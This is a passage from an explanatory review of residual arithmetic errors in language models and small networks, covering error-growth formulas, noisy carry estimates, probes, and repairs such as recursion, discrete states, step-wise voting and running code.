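| Reversing a list | 61 (4.2) | 66 (4.2) | 141 (1.8) |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding | 102 (13.9) | 45 (2.8) | 132 (1.0) |
| Choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum | 88 (11.1) | 51 (4.2) | 82 (13.6) |
| Tower of Hanoi (moving discs between pegs) | 62 (3.2) | 34 (3.4) | 115 (3.0) |
| Addition | 16 (1.5) | 16 (2.3) | formula fails |
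| Addition with a prescribed method | 24 (3.5) | 32 (3.1) | 21 (0.6) |
| Binary addition | 11 (9.5) | 15 (5.2) | 14 (8.1) |
| Multiplying by 7,869 | 7 (2.5) | 8 (5.5) | 11 (4.8) |

The fitted curves followed the measured accuracy closely in most cases, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, so no single set of slightly wrong weights could describe its behaviour. They then prompted the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse and pair them, add each pair and pass on the carries. With this prompt, the formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. That supports their explanation, although the new prompt also made the model write out far more steps.

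If stray attention causes the errors, making the digits easier to tell apart should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that a power of x marked each digit's place. The length 1/√r rose from 7 digits to 16, and the model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also included an instruction to check the conversions carefully, which may account for part of the gain.

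The parameter q is harder to interpret. On the multiply-and-add task, the plausible wrong answers are the same for every model, yet q is 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fits also can't determine how the noise grows. Averaged over all tasks and models, a variance proportional to c fits as well as one proportional to c². Raju and Netrapalli chose c² because it gives smaller values of q. The data therefore support the shape of the curve better than the explanation for it.

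### Whether one error makes another more likely

A simpler formula assumes independent errors with the same probability p at every step, which gives an accuracy of (1 − p)ⁿ over n steps. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper on long chains of reasoning, proposes something in between:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d/L,

where ε(d) is the error rate at step d, ε₀ is the rate at the start, and γ/L is the amount it rises with every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a rise of 0.1 percentage points per step for GPT-4o. Even with ε₀ = 0, the model would then have only a 27% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right.

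The table compares the three formulas after matching them at length 100. The middle column takes ε₀ as 0.

| Length | Constant error rate | Error rate rising with each step | Accumulated noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 16% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 0.07% | 6% |

The formulas differ most on short problems, where residual errors are of most interest. At length 20, the formula for a constant error rate gives 9% wrong answers, while the one for accumulated noise gives about one in 70 billion. No test of 200 problems could check the second figure. That figure also depends on the assumption that the noise is normally distributed, which Raju and Netrapalli chose for simplicity and which always leaves some chance of a large error. If the noise had an upper limit, the same argument could give no errors at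 all on short inputs, because choosing a discrete token at every step removes any error below the threshold.

Bie and colleagues found support for a constant error rate. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, the chance that it gets exactly i of them right before its first error is p(1 − p)^i. They set p for each model to match its overall error rate and compared the predicted positions of the first error with the actual ones. The two often agreed well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

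Raju and Netrapalli reject the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. They found that a constant error rate per output token fits their data poorly, but they don't quantify the mismatch. They also argue that errors should be related because the same faulty weights act at every step.

The two findings can both be true. The sums in the carry test all had the same number of close carries and similar lengths, so the test couldn't show whether p rises with length. If p is proportional to the length of the sum, errors within a 75-digit sum would still be independent, as Bie and colleagues found, but accuracy across lengths would follow the middle column of the table, and no constant rate would fit it. Measuring p separately at several lengths would test this. The carry test also left out misalignments, which spoil a whole answer at once and make up most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors,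 whereas Raju and Netrapalli counted every wrong answer.

Other tasks provide more direct evidence that errors at different steps are not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can follow chains of stated equivalences. DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% for chains of three steps to 0.78% for chains of seven. If the risk per step were constant, it would have risen only to about 0.09%.

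None of the three formulas describes the newest models well. Together, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got 37 of 40 sums right with 300-digit numbers and 36 of 40 with 1,000-digit numbers. When fitted to the 300-digit result, a constant error rate predicts 77% accuracy at 1,000 digits, a rising error rate predicts 42%, and accumulated noise with q = 2 predicts 21%, all below the 90% observed. However, the margin of error is wide with only 40 sums at each length, and the models may have worked differently on longer numbers, for example by splitting them into blocks or checking more.

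### How language models add in their heads

A language model that answers an arithmetic problem without writing out steps has to compute the answer internally. Nikankin and others (2025) studied such answers mainly in Llama models. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, a problem activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that all raise the score of the correct answer. For 47 + 38, one mechanism might raise the scores of all answers between 80 and 89, and another those of all answers ending in 5. Together, such mechanisms can be right on nearly all inputs even though no single one is. The remaining errors would then occur where several mechanisms fail on the same input. The pizza network for modular addition similarly depends on combining circles with different weak spots.

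Work on how models represent numbers suggests where such mechanisms might come from. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models place numbers along a helix (recounted in *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026). The position along the helix's axis can represent a number's size, and the position around the axis can represent a remainder, as on the circles in modular addition networks. To add a and b, the models combine their positions on the helix to get the position of a + b. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the input representations of numbers in eight models from three families and found the same 63 dominant frequencies in all eight. Probes built from sine waves recovered numbers from the models' inner layers, in most cases with over 90% accuracy. Štefánik and colleagues also report that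 making these waves more regular reduces arithmetic errors.

Other researchers have found that models compute the size of an answer and its last digit along separate paths. According to Bolton and colleagues, Zhou and others found that feed-forward layers approximate the size of a sum, while attention layers compute remainders. Lindsey and others found that Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise combined a rough estimate with remembered digit sums.

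Two such paths can give an exact answer even though one of them is approximate. For 47 + 38, one path gives the last digit, 5, and the other estimates that the sum is between 80 and 89, which leaves only 85. This works whenever the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers that include the right one. If the estimate were 86 to 95 instead, the answer would be 95, which is off by exactly 10. The error would look like a wrongly added carry, although the model never carried anything.

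Errors in multiplication also suggest that some models compute different properties of a digit separately. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 products of numbers with up to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% of them right. When the tens digit of its answer was wrong, that digit still had the correct parity in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44% expected by chance. A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine the digit, so the model may have computed the parity correctly and the remainder incorrectly. The pattern was not general. The rate was 69.5% for the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and at chance level for a Llama and a Gemma model. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, not their internal values.

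### A continuous signal for the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a mechanism for close carry errors. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Like the small adders, the model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate each carry. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential Φ of a column as the total value of the digits to its right, in units of that column. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits contribute 14/10 and the units digits 11/100, so Φ is 1.51. The correct carry is Φ rounded down, which is 1.

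In their account, the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is near a whole number and rare halfway between two. This is what Wen and colleagues observed, and the best fit had σ = 0.05. A potential of 1.01 then gives a wrong carry 42% of the time. At 1.51, the noise would have to be about ten times its standard deviation.

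The close carries of Bie and colleagues are a special case. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 gives the next column a potential between 0.9 and 1.0, and a total of 10 gives it a potential between 1.0 and 1.1. With σ = 0.05, about 98% of the errors around the threshold at 1 would fall between 0.9 and 1.1. The larger models may well have a different noise level, but noisy rounding would explain why their carry errors concentrate at totals of 9 and 10.

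A model that estimates carries in this way can't execute addition exactly. The potential for the thousands column is 0.999 in 555 + 444 and 1.000 in 555 + 445. Each further column that sums to 9 makes this difference ten times smaller, so with fixed noise the model soon gets the carry right only about half the time. The small adders of Quirke and colleagues avoid this by using a third value for undecided columns. A language model can avoid it by writing out the column sums from right to left before it gives the answer.

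The mechanism does not extend to multiplication, at least in small models. Bolton and colleagues fitted the same formula to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, and it did worse than assuming a constant error rate. They suggest that adding several partial products makes the potentials much larger and more variable.

### Correct values behind wrong answers

Wen and colleagues also trained probes on the model's final layer. One probe was 98.8% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write, and another was 94.9% accurate at predicting the correct digit. The layer therefore often contains the right digit even when the model writes a wrong one.

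Replacing the model's output with that of a correct-digit probe corrected about 32% of the wrong digits but introduced errors in 2.3% of the right ones, and accuracy per digit rose from 86.3% to 89.1%. This probe could not recover the correct digit for most errors.

A further experiment by Wen and colleagues traced most of the errors to the carry. They computed each digit from two probed values, the column's own digit sum and the carry potential, and got 86.7% of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the probed carry with the true one, but only to 90.5% when they replaced the probed digit sum instead.

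Probes can find information that a network never uses, as Darade and Thorat showed. Wen and colleagues therefore also pushed the model's final-layer values in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, and the output switched between 4 and 5. Cases near the boundary needed a smaller push to switch than typical correct cases did. This is good evidence that the model's choice depends on a continuous carry signal, though the published example covers only one digit position and one digit sum. The experiment does not show how earlier layers compute the signal.

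### Guessing when the problem gets long

If the errors come from accumulated noise, the model keeps applying the same method but makes slips. Shojaee and others (2025) proposed that reasoning collapses beyond a certain problem size. In that case, the model stops following the rule, so its wrong answers are no longer failed attempts to apply it.

*RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, tested large language models on grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings. One small grammar has rules that replace S with A B, A with C D and B with E F, and rules that turn C, D, E and F into the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. It generates the string "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". Each test question gave the model a new random grammar, with up to 500 rules of the first kind, and a string of up to 50 symbols. The model had to decide whether the grammar generates the string. The study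 appeared in July 2026, but its OpenAI models took the tests in April and May 2025. The best of these, o3, was right 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. All eight models in the study did worse on larger grammars and longer strings, and near the upper limits their accuracy was close to that of guessing.

Standard algorithms for this task do about eight times as much work when the string's length doubles. The five OpenAI models wrote more reasoning as strings got longer until they reached about a tenth of the permitted tokens, then wrote less for still longer strings. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, these models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. Their guesses were also biased toward one answer. GPT-4.1-mini and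 GPT-4.1-nano accepted nearly every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings. The reasoning of o3 is hidden, so its switch to guessing is inferred from the falling number of tokens.

*LinAlg-Bench* (2026) reports a similar change for determinants, which are numbers computed from a square table by a fixed rule. On 3 × 3 tables, 64% of failures were slips in carrying out the calculation. On 5 × 5 tables, 47% of failures were made-up answers, and in most of those the model openly abandoned the calculation. The models could still describe the right method before they failed to use it. It is hard to tell how sudden the change is, because the calculation also grows from a sum of 6 products to a sum of 120 between these sizes.

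Raju and Netrapalli offer their Tower of Hanoi results as evidence against a collapse. Their prompt included a simple rule for finding each move, so the model didn't have to plan, and accuracy still fell along the predicted curve. But a model can abandon a method provided in the prompt. If the length at which it stops using the method varies from problem to problem, its average accuracy will fall along a similar S-shaped curve, so a good fit can't distinguish the two explanations.

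The models' reasoning and wrong answers are better evidence, and they suggest that the cause depends on the task. Guessing is more likely in long grammar problems, because models wrote less as the problems got harder, which noise in attention doesn't explain. Slips are more likely in addition, because wrong sums so often begin with a carry from a column that adds up to 9, which guessing doesn't explain. In the 1,000-digit sums, running out of tokens was a third cause for late-2026 models. Gemini 4 Argon ran out on 8 of the 11 that it got wrong.

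## Attempts to remove the remaining errors

A repair that works is evidence about what caused the errors. Adding rare inputs to the training data made the histogram networks exact and helped the two-layer adders with long carry cascades, so a shortage of examples had contributed to both problems. The same repair failed for the one-layer adder, which suggested a fault in its design. Other repairs change the training objective, the architecture or how people use the trained network.

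### A missing running sum

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the units digit of the answer first. After training on 80,800 examples, it got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the products. A 12-layer network did no better. (They also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95%, so size may help over a wider range.)

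The small network quickly learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. To see why these are hard, write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two numbers, with the units digits at position 0. Each column k of the answer has a running sum

Sₖ = (the sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before. The last digit of Sₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits form the next carry. For 47 × 38, the units column gives 7 × 8 = 56, so the network should write 6 and carry 5. The tens column gives 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 + 5 = 58, and the hundreds column gives 4 × 3 + 5 = 17, which completes the answer 1786. With four-digit numbers, the fourth-lowest digit of the answer already depends on ten products of digits.

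Bai and colleagues used a different training method with the same small architecture, and the resulting network got all 1,000 test products right. The training examples at first included the written-out partial products and running totals. After every pass through the data, the researchers removed eight tokens of this working, until only the question and answer remained. Linear probes recovered the running sums from this network's internal values much more accurately than from those of the failing network.

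This suggested that the failing network lacked the running sums. To test this, Bai and colleagues again trained a network on questions and answers alone, but added a second loss. They attached a linear formula to two attention heads in the second layer and penalized the network whenever the formula's output differed from the correct Sₖ. Accuracy rose to 99%. The two-layer design could therefore represent the rule almost completely, but ordinary training had failed to find suitable weights.

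An accuracy of 99% is still not exact execution, since it leaves about 810,000 wrong answers among the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Even the network that got all 1,000 test answers right could have an error rate of 0.3%, or about 240,000 wrong answers. The added loss also works only for multiplication, and someone must already know which intermediate values the network needs.

The errors may come partly from how the problem is written down. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits depend on one another only because the problem is written as a single line of text. When the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional table, a network that repeatedly applies one local operation needs only 321 weights. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a transformer can learn the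 carries in four-digit multiplication if there are separators between the digits.

A repair that fails can also help locate an error. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer transformer learned to write out partial products before the answer, yet it got no multi-digit products right. For 983 × 43, it correctly listed 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. The network could add two numbers almost perfectly, but the format required it to add as many as nine in one step, so writing out the partial products only moved the difficulty to the final sum.

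### Recursion and a proof for every length

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) instead changed the structure of the computation. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, an earlier design by Reed and de Freitas in which a recurrent network works on a scratchpad. At each step, the network reads a small part of the scratchpad and either calls a subprogram or performs a basic action, such as writing a digit. It trains on records of every call in a correct run.

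In the original version of addition, one long call works through all the columns, and the network's internal state carries over from each column to the next. In the recursive version, the addition program adds one column, moves left and calls itself. Each call resets the internal state to zero, so column 5,000 starts from the same state as column 1.

This makes a proof possible. Each call runs for a fixed number of steps and covers only two neighbouring columns, so there is a finite number of situations in which the network can find itself. Cai and colleagues constructed 20,181 addition problems that together contain all of these situations. The network handled every one correctly, so it adds numbers of any length. (The set assumes two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, and they note that a somewhat larger set would remove this restriction.)

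After training on 200 sums of numbers with at most three digits, the original version of addition also worked at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. That network may be exact too, but no finite set of problems can confirm it, because a longer number could put its internal state outside the range tested. When both versions trained on only five one-digit sums, the recursive one correctly added long numbers whose columns repeated those sums, but the original one failed. After training on four arrays of five numbers, the original version of quicksort, a standard sorting method, sorted 73% of arrays of length 11, 30% of length 20 and none of length 70. The recursive version sorted all of them. Both versions trained on the same arrays, so the failures probably came from information that the internal state had accumulated, such as the length of the array.

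These proofs depend on careful design. A single array of ten numbers was enough to verify quicksort, but only because the network receives the result of each comparison instead of comparing the numbers itself. An earlier formulation of quicksort worked just as well in practice, but its complexity made it hard to work out which cases to check.

### Rounding the internal state

Rounding the state, like resetting it, can stop errors from building up. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to execute algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. One such algorithm finds the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. After every step, the network rounds the state of each node and edge to one of a fixed set of states. With hard attention, each node reads only one neighbour at a time, which avoids the blurring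 of softmax on large inputs. Distances and other numbers stay outside the rounded states, and the network only selects operations on them, such as keeping a number or passing it on.

The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and made no errors on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes in any of six tasks. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, the better of two older designs got 98.5% of the nodes right on 1,600-node graphs but almost never got every node in a graph right. Without the rounding, the new network did no better than the older ones. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also checked every possible combination of states and messages against the algorithm. Since each step depends only on these states and messages, this proves that the network is correct on graphs of any size.

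*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) supports the idea that rounding works by removing noise. Its recurrent transformer slowly lost accuracy on larger inputs when its internal states remained continuous, even though training supervised every step. Rounding the states between steps prevented noise from accumulating. Randomly corrupting some states during training taught the network to correct earlier mistakes, which made it more robust.

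But rounding can't supply a rule the network hasn't learned. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) built a network with six discrete states for insertion sort, which moves each number leftwards until it reaches its place. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128. This required an extra loss that taught one part of the network to recognise when a number had reached its place. Without that loss, the network sorted no lists, not even those of 16, although it still received supervision on its discrete states and on the movement of the numbers.

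They also found that supervising the steps did not make a standard network with continuous states follow them. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on each of 64 test lists, but in half of the cases they could already decode a sorted list from the network's internal values by step 4, so it was apparently taking a shortcut.

A later method needs less supervision. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small controllers that move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training examples show what a correct program reads, writes and does next, but not its internal states. After training on 250 decimal additions with numbers of at most three digits, several controllers added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest in the tests. Adding two such numbers made entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 actions, all of which must be correct.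 Success depended on the training schedule.

Even results like these do not prove exactness. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that behaves correctly on every binary sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for any two controllers, an input length such that if the two agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. Such a length can be calculated for finite automata, but a controller that can write on an unlimited grid can be as powerful as any computer program.

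They therefore extracted a finite machine from each network, for example by grouping nearly identical internal states. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then proved that eight of these machines are exact, covering binary and decimal addition and multiplication as well as the simulation of arbitrary programs. The proofs extend to the original networks only if the networks' internal values always stay close enough to the machines' states. Tests support this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

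### Voting on every step

If errors are random, repeating a calculation and comparing the results can remove them without any change to the network. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and requested each move separately. Each request contained only the general method, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The system collected answers for each move until one had k more votes than any other.

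To work out how reliable this is, suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The vote ends when either the right or the wrong answer leads by k. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is

p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w.

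Swapping right and wrong throughout turns it into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k).

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the total probabilities of a right and a wrong decision have the same ratio. The two totals add up to 1, which gives

P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

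A task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the result for p = 0.99 and a million steps.

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of an error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 100% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 64% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 1.0% | 4.1 |
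| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.01% | 5.1 |

With a lead of 5, a million-step task fails about once in 10,000 runs. Each vote added to the lead makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

Voting has to happen at every step, because two answers that each covered many moves would seldom agree completely. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per request.

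In the actual run, gpt-4.1-mini made about one error per 1,000 short responses, so a lead of 3 votes was enough. The system completed all the moves without an error. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a more general version, in which the model splits the problem into parts and votes on the split, on multiplication. It solved every five-digit test problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

### When the wrong answer is more likely

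The formula also shows when voting does harm. If p is 0.4 and all the wrong votes agree, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but a lead of 5 lowers this to 12% and a lead of 10 to 1.7%. One such step among a million is enough to ruin most runs, and asking for more votes makes it worse. (If the wrong votes are spread over many answers, p can be below one half, as long as no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.)

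GPT-4's bias towards probable text is an error of this kind. Where it returned "own" more often than the correct "owl", voting would have made the mistake nearly certain. Combining several networks does not help either if they all make the same mistake, as Neural GPU adders did with long carries.

Even the Tower of Hanoi run came close to this problem. If errors were independent, a rate of one per 1,000 votes would make the first two votes both wrong on only about one step in the whole task. Both were wrong on many more steps when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, which removed some of these repeated errors. One step still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers they published for that step, the model had read one stack of discs upside down and tried to move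 disc 13 instead of disc 2. These answers disagreed about the resulting position, so the wrong votes were split among different candidates.

Outside rule-based tasks, shared errors can be the norm. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups it predicted worst. Using different models does not fully solve the problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and others that language models often give the same wrong answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes such agreement partly to shared training data and proposes judging the reasoning behind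 each answer instead of counting votes.

Voting therefore also tests whether errors are random or systematic. Errors that disappear as the required lead increases were mostly random, while those that persist or become more frequent are systematic, and removing them requires a different prompt, different training or a different method.

### Handing the calculation to a program

A language model can also avoid doing the arithmetic by writing a short program and running it. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code on sums of up to 100 digits. When it could run code, the model was far more accurate and usually calculated the answer with a few lines of Python. The remaining errors occurred when it ran no code or did not copy the result correctly.

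If the model runs code on a share c of the questions, makes errors at rate e without it and miscopies results at rate m, its total error rate is

(1 − c)·e + c·m,

assuming that the code itself is right. Suppose, for example, that the model runs code 99% of the time, gets half of the long sums wrong without it and miscopies one result in 1,000. It then gets about 0.6% of all sums wrong, and most of these errors come from the 1% of questions on which it ran no code. A larger or faster calculator would change nothing.

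Conventional software around the model can remove both kinds of error by always running the code and inserting the result directly into the answer. The model then only has to translate the question into a program, but György and colleagues identified this step as the weak point of such systems when questions are in ordinary language.

### What each repair guarantees

| Repair | Guarantee | Domain | What it requires |
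|---|---|---|---|
| Added loss for running sums | none; 99% accuracy in tests | products of four-digit numbers | correct running sums for every training example |
| Recursion | proof of exactness | sums of any length, lists and graphs of any size | complete records of a recursive program's calls |
| Discrete states with hard attention | proof of exactness | graphs of any size | the algorithm's states at every step |
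| Machine extracted from a controller | proof for the machine; for the network only under assumptions | numbers of any length | records of reading, writing and moving, and a separate proof for each machine |
| Voting on every step | a calculable chance of success if votes are independent and the right answer is the most likely | tasks that split into small steps | several requests for every step |
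| Running code | exact calculation, but not exact calling or copying | any rule that someone can program | a correct program and software to run it |

If someone can already program a rule, running the code usually takes the least work. The other repairs would be more useful where nobody can write down the steps, but most of them need those steps for training or splitting up the task. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their discrete network on breadth-first search without showing it the intermediate states, it never reached a perfect score. The best versions used their states to count the distance from the starting node, and failed beyond the largest distance they could count.
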